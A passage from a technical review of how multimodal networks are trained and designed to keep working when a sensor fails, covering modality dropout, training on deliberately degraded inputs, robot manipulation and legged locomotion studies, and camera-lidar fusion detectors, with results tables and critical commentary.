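### How often to drop a channel

In the linear example, a little dropout costs almost nothing, and the cost rises steeply at higher rates:

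| Share of examples that lack each sensor | Clean error | Avoidable loss when either sensor fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (even split) | 0 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 1.99 |
| 25% | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| 33% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 9 | 0 |

At a dropout rate of 50 per cent, the model never sees both sensors together in training. It gives each sensor a weight of 3, so it counts z₃ twice when both work.

*AffectVerse* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested three dropout rates in a model that recognises emotions from video, sound and text. The rate is the chance of dropping either the video or the sound, so 0.15 means 7.5 per cent for each. Without dropout, the model scored highest with complete input but lost 5.12 points when a channel was missing. A rate of 0.15 cut that loss by 63 per cent, to about 1.9 points, and lowered the complete-input score by 0.57 points. At 0.30 the loss was only 0.66 points, but the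 complete-input score was 1.95 points lower than without dropout.

Doubling the dropout rate from 0.15 to 0.30 seems to have brought no benefit when a channel was missing. The missing-channel score was 2.5 points below the original complete-input score at the lower rate and 2.6 points below it at the higher rate. These figures add the fall in the complete-input score to the gap between the complete-input and missing-channel scores. The gap narrowed at the higher rate because the model got worse with complete input.

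This calculation assumes that both sets of figures cover the same tests. They may not, because the model trained at 0.15 lost 2.7 points without video and 2.9 without sound in Zhao and colleagues' main results, which cover nine benchmarks.

Yu and colleagues dropped only the video, and their best rate was even lower. The F1 score on their validation videos, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.476 without dropout, 0.503 at a rate of 0.10, 0.482 at 0.15 and 0.473 at 0.20. They give no separate scores for videos with and without a visible face, so the gain could come from either. Resizing the network without any dropout changed the score by up to 0.014, so the differences between the higher rates may be mostly chance.

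### Picking out one voice

Speaker extraction shows the trade-off more clearly, because researchers have scored both networks that lose a channel and networks that never had it. The task is to separate one person's voice from a recording of two people speaking at once. In *Training Strategies for Modality Dropout Resilient Multi-Modal Target Speaker Extraction*, Korse, Elminshawi and colleagues (2025) identified the target speaker to their network with a three-second sample of the person's voice and a video of their lips.

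In modality dropout training, the network received both clues, only the voice sample, or only the video, each a third of the time, the same proportions as in the linear example. Korse and colleagues replaced the encoder's output for a missing clue with zeros.

They also tested multi-task training, which runs every example through the network three times, once for each combination of clues, and averages the losses. This minimises the same kind of average as modality dropout but computes every term in that average at each step. Because of the extra passes, they had to reduce the batch from 20 examples to 7.

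The table shows how much each network improved the recording, in decibels (higher is better). "Global" and "layer" are two ways of normalising values inside the network.

| Training | Both clues | Voice sample only | Lip video only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, global | 14.3 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| Standard, layer | 14.5 | 3.3 | 9.4 |
| Multi-task, global | 14.5 | 10.9 | 14.4 |
| Multi-task, layer | 14.6 | 12.7 | 14.5 |
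| Modality dropout, global | 13.9 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| Modality dropout, layer | 13.9 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| Separate networks with one clue each | – | 12.9 | 13.9 |

With standard training and layer normalisation, losing the video lowered the improvement from 14.5 to 3.3 decibels. A network trained with only the voice sample reached 12.9, so about 1.6 decibels of the loss were unavoidable and 9.6 were avoidable. Modality dropout removed nearly all of the avoidable loss. However, it also lowered the improvement with both clues present by 0.4 to 0.6 decibels, which left the network no better than one that used only the video.

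Korse and colleagues consider modality dropout the better strategy, mainly because it worked equally well with either kind of normalisation. However, multi-task training with layer normalisation did better or about as well in every column of the results. Multi-task training did worse with other normalisation choices, especially in real-time networks. With one kind of normalisation, a real-time network given only the voice sample improved the recording by 8.4 decibels after multi-task training and by 12.2 after modality dropout.

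The two methods also represent a missing clue differently. The multi-task networks received a blank video or silence and passed it through the encoder, whereas the dropout networks received zeros in place of the encoder's output. Using zeros saves computation because the system can skip the encoder when a clue is known to be missing. The experiment doesn't show how much this difference affected the results.

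In another test, the network had no voice sample from the speaker in advance. It used the lip video for the first three seconds, then used the speech it had extracted as the voice sample. When the video was missing for the last three seconds, the network trained with modality dropout performed best, and one of the networks with standard training failed completely. A system can thus use a working modality to obtain a substitute for it, as long as it does so before that modality fails.

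### When dropout creates a bias

The examples so far mostly drop each channel about equally often. If training drops only one channel, it can create a new dependence on the other. Suppose the linear model sometimes loses the camera in training but never the lidar. The loss for z₃ is then

(1 − q)(3 − g₁ − g₂)² + q(3 − g₂)²

where q is the share of examples without the camera. For any q between 0 and 1, this is zero only at g₁ = 0 and g₂ = 3. That is the fully lidar-dependent model described earlier, whose error is 13 when the lidar fails.

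Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames*, found a similar effect in audio-visual speech recognition. These systems use video of the speaker's lips as well as sound, and the video often has gaps because the network connection drops frames or the speaker turns away. Developers usually protect against this by blanking some video frames during training while leaving the sound complete. The researchers used distant-microphone recordings of several people chatting in Mandarin at home with a television on. Speakers overlapped in about half of the test recordings, so the lip video was useful.

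The table shows the percentage of characters each network got wrong when tested with different amounts of the video missing. The last two dropout networks listed also use a remedy that Dai and colleagues devised.

| Training | 0% missing | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 |
| Sound and video, no dropout | 21.14 | 23.77 | 25.57 | 25.87 | 26.65 |
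| Gaps in every training clip | 23.26 | 23.68 | 24.27 | 24.95 | 25.91 |
| Gaps in half of the clips | 21.72 | 22.56 | 23.37 | 24.46 | 25.64 |
| Gaps in half, starting from the no-dropout network | 21.53 | 22.47 | 23.65 | 24.55 | 25.90 |
| The same with a teacher | 21.11 | 21.77 | 22.78 | 24.02 | 25.45 |
| The same with a teacher and adapters | 21.11 | 21.77 | 22.78 | 24.02 | 24.94 |

Without modality dropout, the network that used video made more errors than the sound-only network once half of the video was missing. Training with gaps in the video of every clip reduced the errors caused by missing video, but it raised the error rate with complete video from 21.14 to 23.26 per cent, losing more than half of the improvement from adding video. Keeping half of the training clips complete reduced this increase to about 0.6 percentage points.

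Dai and colleagues attribute this drawback to a growing reliance on sound. As they raised the dropout rate, the network's transcripts and intermediate-layer features became more similar to those of a sound-only network. They compared the features on clips with complete video, so missing video alone does not explain the similarity. The linear example suggests that these networks should also be more vulnerable to a loss of sound, but the tests removed only video.

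Their remedy is a form of knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The "teacher" is the network trained without dropout, which always receives the complete video. The "student" has the same design and starts with the same parameters, but its video has gaps. Its training loss is

0.1 × (difference from the teacher's features) + 0.9 × (ordinary speech recognition loss)

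The student therefore has to use sound and incomplete video to reproduce the features that the teacher computes from the complete input. It can partly fill gaps in the video using neighbouring frames and the sound. Training with a teacher reduced errors at every level of missing video compared with the same training without one, and eliminated the extra errors on complete video.

The student still did slightly worse than a sound-only network when all the video was missing. Dai and colleagues therefore added adapters, small sets of extra parameters in the part of the network that handles sound. When there is no video, the system switches the adapters on and skips the video branch. This reduced the error from 25.45 to 24.94 per cent, just below that of the sound-only network. Part of this gain came from training the adapters on extra, artificially varied sound recordings, so the comparison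 with the sound-only network may not be quite fair.

According to Dai and colleagues, earlier studies found that dropping the dominant channel instead of the weaker one reduces the bias and slightly improves results when the input is complete. Doing this requires knowing which channel dominates.

### Targeted Modality Dropout

During training, a recent method estimates which channel dominates and drops it. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a real two-armed robot in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*. The robot's policy receives images from three cameras, a written instruction, and the electric currents in the arms' motors, which indicate contact and force. It learned by imitating 100 human demonstrations of each task.

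The network splits each input into tokens, short lists of numbers that represent pieces of it. The part of the network that generates the movements gives every token an attention weight. Shikada and colleagues average these weights over the layers, add them up for each channel and divide by the total, which gives three shares that add up to 1. They treat a channel's share as the policy's dependence on it. One training step then works as follows:

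1. Take the channel that had the largest share in the previous step as the target.
2. For each example, set all the target's tokens to zero with probability ρ.
3. Run the network and compute the new attention shares p.
4. Update the parameters to reduce the task loss minus 0.001 × H(p).
5. Choose the target for the next step from the new shares.

The entropy of the shares, H(p) = −Σ pₘ log pₘ, is largest when each channel has a third of the attention, so subtracting it from the loss favours equal attention. The probability ρ starts at zero, reaches 0.6 after 60,000 of the 300,000 steps, and falls back to zero over the last 60,000, so training ends with complete input.

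Shikada and colleagues compared this with a baseline that had neither dropout nor the entropy term, and with random dropout, which used the same schedule but chose the target channel at random. They ran each of six tasks five times per condition. In the vision-loss test, the policy had a 10 per cent chance of losing all its image tokens each time it planned a chunk, a short sequence of movements. The table shows how many of the five trials succeeded.

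| Task | Baseline, normal | Baseline, vision loss | Targeted, normal | Targeted, vision loss | Random, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand a bottle upright | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Close a zipper | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a zipper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Put paper in a bin | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pull out a plug | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Total out of 30 | 14 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 4 |

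Under intermittent vision loss, the baseline fell from 14 successes to 2, while the targeted method stayed at 15. The difference between 15 and 2 is probably too large to be due to chance in the trials, but Shikada and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and results might vary more between those. The results for single tasks are much less certain. On the plug task, successes rose from three to five when the robot lost its vision, which is hard to explain except by chance.

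With all sensors working, the targeted method did about as well as the baseline overall, but it never grasped the zipper's tab in five attempts to close the zipper. Shikada and colleagues suggest that relying less on vision may make precise grasping harder, though they did not test this. Both methods succeeded in only about half of the trials, which is low for a robot with no failed sensors.

The robot's commands were also steadier with the targeted method. Commands jumped when a new chunk planned without images arrived. In the baseline, this jump was on average 3.12 times as large as for a chunk planned with images, compared with 2.29 times as large with the targeted method.

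Random dropout succeeded in only 4 of 30 trials with every sensor working, so it was not tested under vision loss. The random version also lacked the entropy term, so this result does not show that targeting made the difference. Random dropout did not fail because it removed vision too often, since it removed vision less often than the targeted version did. At the peak rate of 0.6, random dropout removed each channel from 20 per cent of the examples. The targeted version chose vision as the target in 51 per cent of the steps during the dropout period, the motor currents in 45 per cent and the instruction in 5 per cent, so at the same peak it removed vision from about 31 per cent of the examples.

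The attention shares suggest that the entropy term accounted for much of the balance between modalities. Before dropout began, the shares were already 0.29 for the instruction, 0.37 for vision and 0.34 for the motor currents. Dropout lowered vision's share to 0.19, but it returned to 0.37 when dropout ended, and the final shares were the same as before dropout. With random dropout and no entropy term, vision's final share was 0.95.

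But equal attention does not necessarily mean equal dependence, as the removal tests in *BioSync* showed. Here the entropy term could change the loss by at most about 0.001, yet this was enough to equalise the attention shares. The network may have spread its attention more evenly without relying much less on visual input. Testing two more versions, one with the entropy term alone and one with both random dropout and the entropy term, would help separate the causes.

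The vision-loss test also closely resembled the training, since both set all the image tokens to zero. The targeted policy had practised this for most of its training, but the baseline had never encountered it, so some of the baseline's failures may have come from the unfamiliar input, as in the removal tests described earlier. The test did not include a covered or dirty lens. The losses were also brief, since each chunk had a 90 per cent chance of including images again. Shikada and colleagues did not test how long the robot could keep working without images.

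## Training on deliberately impaired inputs

Researchers can also damage a channel during training instead of removing it, for example by blurring the images or adding errors to the measured distances. This is closer to most real faults, which degrade a signal without eliminating it. It also gives the network a harder problem, because a damaged channel, unlike a missing one, may still be useful, and how much the network should rely on it depends on how bad the damage is.

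### How much weight a doubtful reading deserves

Suppose a model has to estimate z₃, the shared part of the linear example, from the camera alone. Suppose also that z₃ has a variance of 1, and that half of the camera's readings are exact and half contain noise with a variance of 9. The best weight for a reading with noise variance σ² is 1/(1 + σ²), which is 1 for the exact readings and 0.1 for the noisy ones. A model that can distinguish the two has an average squared error of 0.45. A model with one fixed weight does best with a weight of 0.18, and its average error is 0.82, not much better than the 1 it would get by ignoring the camera. Its error is 0.67 even when the camera works perfectly, because training on noisy examples lowers the weight it gives to every reading.

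A network therefore needs a way to detect bad readings. One clue is a reading's size. If z₃ follows a bell curve and rarely goes beyond 3 in either direction, a reading of 6 is almost certainly noise, but a reading of 0.5 could be real or noise. A network with a memory can also compare successive readings, because random noise changes much faster than most things in the world. A network with a second sensor can check one sensor against the other.

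A frozen camera passes the first two checks because its old reading has a plausible value and doesn't jump. Faulty data can also do more harm than missing data. In the earlier calculation, a stale reading could cause up to twice the error of a blackout.

### What to damage, how badly and when

Damaging a channel in training also changes how much the model depends on the others. Suppose training adds noise with variance s₁ to the camera's copy of z₃ and s₂ to the lidar's copy. The best weights on the two copies, g₁ and g₂, then satisfy

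s₁g₁ = s₂g₂

When a camera and a lidar carry the same signal, the best weighting gives the camera twice the lidar's weight if the lidar's noise has twice the variance, and all of the weight if only the lidar is noisy, however weak that noise is. A researcher who damages one channel to prepare a model for its failure can therefore make the model depend on the other. Dai and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained speech recognisers with gaps only in the video. Kim and Ghosh's method of adding noise to each sensor in turn makes this less likely.

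Barnum, Talukder and Yue (2020), in *On the Benefits of Early Fusion in Multimodal Representation Learning*, produced the same effect in deep networks that identified digits from a handwritten image and a recording of someone saying the digit. They trained 16 networks, each with a different mix of white noise in the two channels, and tested each on 100 mixes. Networks trained with fairly clear images and noisy sound relied on the images, and changing the noise in the sound hardly affected their accuracy. Networks trained with noisier images and clearer sound relied on the sound instead. The task and the network design were the same, so the training noise alone determined which modality the networks relied on.

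The same experiment shows why it is hard to choose how much noise to use in training. Networks trained with mild noise in both channels did well when the test inputs were cleaner than the training inputs, but worse when they were noisier. But heavier training noise can lower accuracy on clean inputs, which Barnum and colleagues saw most clearly in networks that had only sound.

Severity can also change during training. In the linear model, noise that lasts until the end changes which weights are best. If the noise instead fades to nothing, every split with g₁ + g₂ = 3 is equally good on the final, clean data, and the noise affects only which split training reaches. Lasting noise makes sense for a robot that must work with bad readings, and fading noise for one whose sensors work but whose network neglects some of them.

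### A walking robot with an unreliable map

A four-legged robot can walk by proprioception alone, but it then has to bump into a step before it can react. With lidar or depth cameras, software can build an elevation map, a grid of ground heights around the robot, so the robot can lift its feet in time. This map is often wrong outdoors. Snow can leave it empty, a shiny metal floor can appear as a trench, and an overhanging branch can appear as a tall obstacle. When the feet slip, the robot misjudges its position, so the map shifts.

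In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained a controller for the ANYmal robot in simulation to cope with such maps. A teacher policy first learned by trial and error, with perfect knowledge of the terrain, the friction and any pushes on the body. A student policy then learned to imitate the teacher's movements using only what the real robot would have: proprioception and 208 height readings from the map, 52 around each foot.

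The student's height readings contained errors. Some were vertical, and others came from shifting the measured spot sideways. At the start of each training episode, the simulator chose one of three conditions:

| Share of episodes | Errors in the heights | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Small | A map in normal use |
| 30% | Large, and shared by all the points around a foot | A shifted map, or soft ground |
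| 10% | Large, and separate for every point | No terrain information at all |

A network can cope with separate errors by averaging, but shared errors call for a different response. Suppose each of the 52 heights around a foot has its own random error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The error in their average then has a standard deviation of only about 1.4 centimetres. If all 52 heights are wrong by the same 10 centimetres, their average is too. The simulator also kept some errors constant for a whole episode, so averaging over time could not remove them. The student began training with no errors in its heights, and Miki and colleagues steadily made the errors more severe between the 20th and the 100th epoch.

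The student combines its inputs in a recurrent network, which carries a memory h from one step to the next:

b′, h = RNN(p, e, h)

α = sigmoid(gₐ(b′))

b = g_b(b′) + α ⊙ e

Here p is the proprioceptive input, e is a list of features computed from the heights, and gₐ and g_b are small networks. The gate α contains a number between 0 and 1 for each terrain feature, where 1 lets the feature through and 0 blocks it. The result, b, is the student's working estimate of its surroundings, which the rest of the network uses to choose movements. Because α depends on the memory and proprioception as well as the map, a foot that hits something where the map shows flat ground can reduce the map's influence on the next steps.

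The student learned this without a hand-written rule, by minimising the squared difference between its movements and the teacher's, plus half the squared error in reconstructing the true terrain and other hidden facts from b. The second term trains the network to infer the terrain as well as copy the teacher.

Miki and colleagues then ran the controller on the real robot without further training. When the robot stepped on a foam block that looked solid, its estimate of the ground's height at first followed the map, then dropped as the foot sank, and stayed low after the foot left the block. A clear acrylic step was almost invisible to the sensors, so the robot walked as if on flat ground until it touched the step, then raised its estimate and changed its gait.

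In another test, the robot went up and down two stairs with its sensors covered. It struck the first riser, adjusted and climbed. On the way down it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance. The bump and the hard landing were largely unavoidable, since a robot that cannot see a stair has to find it by touch.

When the sensors were covered, the policy received much the same input as in the worst of the three training conditions, because the robot's software fills in random heights where the map has no data. If the software had filled the gaps with zeros, the policy might have treated them as flat ground.

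An earlier controller that used only proprioception reached 0.6 metres a second on flat ground, compared with 1.2 for the new one. The earlier controller began to fail at steps of 20 centimetres, while the new one reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5. These figures show the benefit of having a map, but not of training with simulated map errors. The new controller's field record is more relevant to the simulated errors. A robot using it completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike without falling, and four robots using it covered more than 1,700 metres of underground courses, also without a fall, in a competition with dust, fog, water and smoke. Isolating the effect of the simulated errors would require testing a controller trained on perfect maps over the same ground.

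The robot's sensors cannot detect the ground beyond a cliff edge, and the controller acts as if the surface continues, so Miki and colleagues warn that the robot might step off and fall. The network has learned to estimate the terrain well from a poor map, but not to move more carefully when the estimate is uncertain, for instance by probing with a foot.

### Blurring the images so that a robot learns to use force

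Impairment that fades over training suits robot arms that can measure contact forces but hardly use them. *FACTR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used arms that have cameras and also measure the external forces on their joints. The force readings stay near zero until an arm touches something, so for much of a demonstration they barely distinguish one moment from the next. A policy that imitates the demonstrations therefore tends to rely on the images and neglect the forces.

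FACTR, which stands for Force-Attending Curriculum Training, begins with heavily blurred images and sharpens them as training goes on. In the simplest schedule, the amount of blur at step n out of N is

σₙ = σ₀(1 − n/N)

where σ₀ is the initial amount. Under extreme blur all images look nearly alike, so the network can tell examples apart only by the forces. This resembles the head start in the linear example, where the slower channel keeps much of the shared weight that it gained early on. The blur can also act on the features that an image encoder has computed, and the main experiments used this version.

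Liu and colleagues tested four tasks: lifting a box with two arms, tipping an object upright against a corner, moving soft fruit, and rolling dough. They also knocked the box down after the robot had lifted it to see whether the robot could lift it again. The table shows results for objects that were not in the training data.

| Policy | Average success on the four tasks | Second lift of the box |
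|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 21.3% | 4 of 30 |
| Camera and force, ordinary training | 61.2% | 16 of 30 |
| Camera and force, FACTR | 87.5% | 27 of 30 |

Fading blur therefore added about 26 percentage points to the benefit of having force readings. The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 43 per cent, a relative gain. On the objects used in training, the three policies did about equally well on most tasks, so testing with familiar objects would have hidden most of the difference. The exception was rolling dough, which the camera-only policy failed completely. The images look much the same throughout the rolling motion, while the forces rise and fall with it.

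After someone knocked the box down, the robot often stood still under the camera-only policy. When the arms lose the box, the force readings return to their earlier values, so a policy that uses them has a clear sign to start again.

Liu and colleagues also compared fading blur with constant blur, on the tipping task and new objects. Policies trained with constant blur or downsampling succeeded in 16 of 25 trials on average, compared with 19 for those trained with a fading version. Neither the shape of the schedule nor the choice between blurring images and features made a consistent difference. The gap between 16 and 19 is small for 25 trials, though it recurred in most variants. It may be partly because the policies trained with constant blur were not given sharp images until the test.

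All these trials used a working camera, so they show that the policy makes better use of force, not that it could finish a task without images. Training ends with sharp images, and the policy could depend on vision again by then. Shikada and colleagues point out that degrading the images reduces reliance on vision without checking which channel is dominant. If a policy already depended mostly on force, blurred images would presumably make the imbalance worse.

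### Grey images before colour

A related idea comes from research on how children learn to see. Newborns have poor colour vision and acuity, and both improve over the first months and years. *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues* (2024), a paper in *Science* led by Marin Vogelsang, Lukas Vogelsang and Priti Gupta, suggests that poor colour vision early in life is useful because it teaches the brain to recognise objects without relying on colour.

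Some children in India who were born with dense cataracts gained sight after surgery and had good colour vision as soon as they could see. According to MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color*, these children were much worse at recognising objects in black-and-white pictures than in colour ones, whereas children with normal sight did equally well with both.

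Wallis and Martin dispute the comparison between the groups in *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition* (2025), a reanalysis of the same data submitted to the *Journal of Robustness Reports*. Some of the children with normal sight scored close to 100 per cent, which left them little room to improve when colour was added. Wallis and Martin therefore measured changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On that scale, a rise from 90 to 95 per cent counts as much as a rise from 50 to 68. They found the data between 3 and 33 times more probable if colour helped both groups equally than if it helped the late-sighted children more.

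Henrik Singmann, who refereed Wallis and Martin's paper, confirmed their result but found that the difference between the groups returned when he analysed plain percentages. He thinks the choice between the two analyses depends on which statistical assumptions one finds more believable. Wallis and Martin also noted in an earlier version of their paper that every participant saw the grey pictures before the colour ones, so practice could account for some of the improvement with colour. The claim that late-sighted children depend more on colour is therefore uncertain.

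The neural network experiments do not depend on the children's data. The Vogelsang team trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, in three ways, using grey images then colour, colour only, and colour then grey. The grey-first network recognised both kinds of image well, while the colour-only network did poorly on grey images. The colour-first network also did worse on grey images than the grey-first network, even though it had trained on them last. MIT News reports that the grey-first network learned to use brightness and barely changed its method when colour images were introduced, while the colour-first network changed its method when grey images were introduced, but not enough.

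In a follow-up on two types of cell in the visual pathway, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025) combined two impairments, blur and missing colour (*Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*). They trained one version of AlexNet on blurred grey images for 100 epochs and then on sharp colour images for another 100, and trained a second on sharp colour images for all 200. At the end of training, the first network's earliest filters responded less to colour and fine detail than the second's. Its internal activity also changed less when the researchers blurred an image or removed its colour. These differences held across five training runs and several versions of the network.

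The first network also classified objects more by shape and less by texture. Vogelsang and colleagues abolished this preference by disabling fewer than a quarter of the filters, those least sensitive to colour. Disabling the same number of the most colour-sensitive filters had no comparable effect. The preference for shape therefore seems to depend on the filters that respond mainly to brightness, which the early grey images favoured.

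Early blur may have other benefits. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* (2023) found that starting with blurred images helped a network learn everyday object categories.

Colour is only one cue within vision, however. A camera that loses colour still records the scene, and every colour image in training also contains the brightness pattern of a grey image. These studies support the idea that early impairment can have lasting effects on what a network uses, as in FACTR, but they do not show what happens when the whole camera fails. They also do not contradict the finding of *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* that training on one modality before adding others can harm their integration, because a grey image simplifies an input without withholding a separate sensor.

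### Faults that were not in the training

Developers cannot simulate every fault, so it matters whether training on one kind of damage helps with another. The results above suggest that a network learns to use the information that simulated damage leaves intact, and that it also copes better with other faults that leave the same information intact. For example, grey images preserve brightness, and the network trained on them first also coped with images whose hues had been changed. In Miki and colleagues' worst training condition, only proprioception is reliable, which is also true when snow empties the map or someone covers the sensors.

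Training on random pixel noise may do little to prepare a network for glare. Noise in one pixel is independent of the noise in its neighbours, so a network can recover an edge by averaging over a small area. Low sun can turn a whole region white, and averaging within that region recovers nothing. The network then has to use the rest of the picture or another sensor, which training on pixel noise does little to teach. Blur also differs from glare because it removes fine detail everywhere but keeps the large shapes.

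A network can recognise a stale frame only by comparing it with earlier frames or with another sensor, so training that damages each image separately gives it no practice at this. A frozen lidar could be particularly confusing for a walking robot. If the lidar keeps sending the same scan while the robot moves, and the mapping software places each scan relative to the robot's current position, an obstacle in the scan will appear to move with the robot. None of the three map conditions in Miki and colleagues' training reproduces this directly, although the shared offsets might help a little.

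A simulated fault can match a real one in type but not in timing. Shikada and colleagues note that their random losses of camera images do not represent how particular sensor faults develop over time. A loose connector may work for an hour and then fail for ten seconds, and a policy trained only on isolated gaps will not have learned to manage for that long without images.

Networks can also exploit flaws in a simulation. When Miki and colleagues modelled stairs as a grid of heights, the risers came out slightly sloped instead of vertical. The policy learned to take advantage of the slopes and then did poorly on real stairs, so they rebuilt the simulated stairs from boxes. Simulated faults carry the same risk. If a program always draws dirt on a lens as a grey disc with a sharp edge, a network may learn to detect the edge, which real dirt might not have.

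A test that uses the same fault generator as the training would miss such a shortcut. A better test uses types of fault that were kept out of training. Possenti and colleagues' simulated faults would provide enough variety for this, but the final test still has to include real sensors affected by mud, glare and loose cables.

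## Fusion designs that keep working when a sensor is missing

Training on simulated sensor faults helps only if data from the working sensor can still reach the network's output. In several well-known detectors for self-driving cars, camera data cannot reach the output once the lidar fails.

These systems do 3D object detection, drawing a box in space around each car, pedestrian or other object and classifying it. Most results below come from nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras and a lidar. Scores are mean average precision over ten object classes.

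### Candidate objects proposed from lidar

TransFusion, a detector from 2022, works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the point cloud into features on a grid of the ground.
2. The detector proposes a box wherever these features resemble an object.
3. It projects each box onto the camera images and collects the image features there.
4. It uses those features to refine the box and its label.

If the lidar returns no points, step 2 produces no useful boxes, so step 3 has nowhere to collect image features from. The detector may then miss a pedestrian in plain view of a working camera. Other detectors attach image features to individual lidar points, so they can't use those features when there are no points.

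In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, Kaicheng Yu and colleagues (2022) tested three fusion detectors by adding simulated faults to recorded drives. All three scored 0 without lidar points. TransFusion scored 66.9 with full input and 64.4 when the front camera was the only camera working. Its score fell to 34.6 when the lidar lost all its points on about half of the objects, although the cameras still showed those objects. It fell to 33.4 when the lidar repeated old frames for half of the recording, but only to 65.9 when the cameras did.

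After one detector, MVX-Net, was also trained on the simulated faults, its average score rose from 44.3 to 49.1 under camera faults but fell from 26.4 to 24.6 under lidar faults. MVX-Net attaches image features to lidar points, which may be why the extra training didn't help with lidar faults.

Kaicheng Yu and colleagues proposed that when one sensor fails, a fusion detector should do no worse than a model built for the other sensor alone. By this standard, about 35 of the 66.9 points that TransFusion lost without lidar were avoidable, because a camera-only detector in their tests scored 34.9.

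### What each sensor added in a 2021 driving model

The model that Mohta and colleagues studied at Uber has a similar dependence on lidar. It uses the positions of lidar points to line up the other sensors' features, so the researchers could remove the camera, the radar and the lidar's intensity readings, which record how strong each echo is, but not the lidar itself.

Training models without the camera, radar or intensity input showed which objects each input mattered for. The camera mattered most for cyclists, less for pedestrians and hardly at all for vehicles. Without it, the pedestrian score within the camera's field of view fell by 1.3 points. Radar mainly helped predict where vehicles would go, and intensity helped most with cyclists.

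They then trained a model with sensor dropout, removing the camera in 20 per cent of examples, the radar in 20 per cent and the intensity in 10 per cent. The table compares this method with ordinary training. The vehicle error is again for predictions three seconds ahead.

| Input removed | Measure | Ordinary, all inputs | Ordinary, input removed | Dropout, input removed | Never had the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
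| Camera | Cyclists in camera view, score | 79.1 | 74.6 | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| Radar | Vehicles, error in cm | 36.0 | 41.3 | 37.7 | 37.3 |
| Lidar intensity | All cyclists, score | 72.9 | 63.7 | 72.2 | 71.6 |

Dropout removed nearly all of the avoidable loss for radar and intensity but made little difference for the camera, where almost none of the loss was avoidable. With every input working, detection scores changed by at most 0.6 points, and the vehicle error rose from 36.0 to 36.8 centimetres. Setting the camera's features to zero in training worked better than feeding the camera network a black image.

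### Two streams that meet in one map

A detector can avoid lidar proposals by processing each sensor's data separately and placing the features in a common map. *BEVFusion* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses a bird's-eye-view map, a grid of the ground around the car with a list of features in each cell. Lidar points already have positions in space, so their features fit into the grid easily. Image features need an extra step because a pixel has a direction but no distance. For each part of an image, the network estimates the probability of each distance in a range and spreads the features along the line of sight, weighted by those probabilities. It then concatenates the two maps, mixes them with a small layer and passes the result to a detection head, which outputs boxes.

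BEVFusion did much better than TransFusion with a partly blocked lidar. After training that included such faults, BEVFusion scored 41.5 and TransFusion 21.0 with the lidar limited to a 120-degree arc.

However, BEVFusion scored 0.0 when Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested it without lidar for *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*. A separate detector from MIT, also called BEVFusion, scored 0.2. The first BEVFusion's camera stream could detect objects, having scored 22.7 with its own detection head before joint training. But the later layers had always received lidar features in training and had not learned to use the camera's map alone.

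Even camera processing can have a hidden dependence on lidar. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) describes Grace-BEV, a system that can place image features on the map either with guidance from lidar measurements or from the images alone. With the lidar removed, the system scored 0.0 when forced to use the lidar-guided method and 31.6 when it used the image-only method.

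### Averaging and learned channel weights

Concatenation keeps a fixed place for each sensor's features. If the lidar is missing, the system must fill its place with zeros, and the later layers receive an input quite unlike the usual one. *UniBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2024) instead averages the feature maps of whichever sensors are available. The result has the same number of features however many sensors are working, so the system doesn't need to fill in zeros for a missing one.

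In the linear example, averaging works for z₃ but not for colour. The camera and the lidar each provide a copy of z₃, so the average is z₃ whether one or both are working. Only the camera provides colour, so if the lidar contributes zero there, the average contains half of the colour signal when both sensors work and all of it when the lidar fails. No single weight in the next layer is right for both cases. With the same mix of training examples as in the modality dropout table, averaging gives the same errors as rescaling, including 0.8 when both sensors work.

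UniBEV's learned channel weights can fix this. For each feature channel, the fused map is

F = a_C F_C + a_L F_L, with a_C + a_L = 1

where F_C and F_L are the camera and lidar maps. If one sensor is missing, the other's weight becomes 1. In the linear example, the colour channel can take everything from the camera, the depth channel everything from the lidar, and z₃ half from each. Only the unavoidable loss then remains.

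The gains on nuScenes were much smaller:

| Fusion in UniBEV | Both sensors | Lidar only | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 63.8 | 57.6 | 34.4 |
| Averaging | 64.1 | 57.6 | 35.1 |
| Learned channel weights | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |

With only the camera, all three versions scored far higher than a BEVFusion that Wang and colleagues retrained with the same modality dropout, which scored 22.6. The fusion method therefore explains little of UniBEV's advantage. Wang and colleagues attribute it to better alignment, because UniBEV builds both maps with the same kind of encoder. A UniBEV model trained only on cameras scored 36.9, which is 1.9 points more than the fusion model scored without lidar, so only that much of the loss was avoidable. With only lidar, the fusion model scored slightly higher than the version trained on lidar alone, 58.2 to 57.8.

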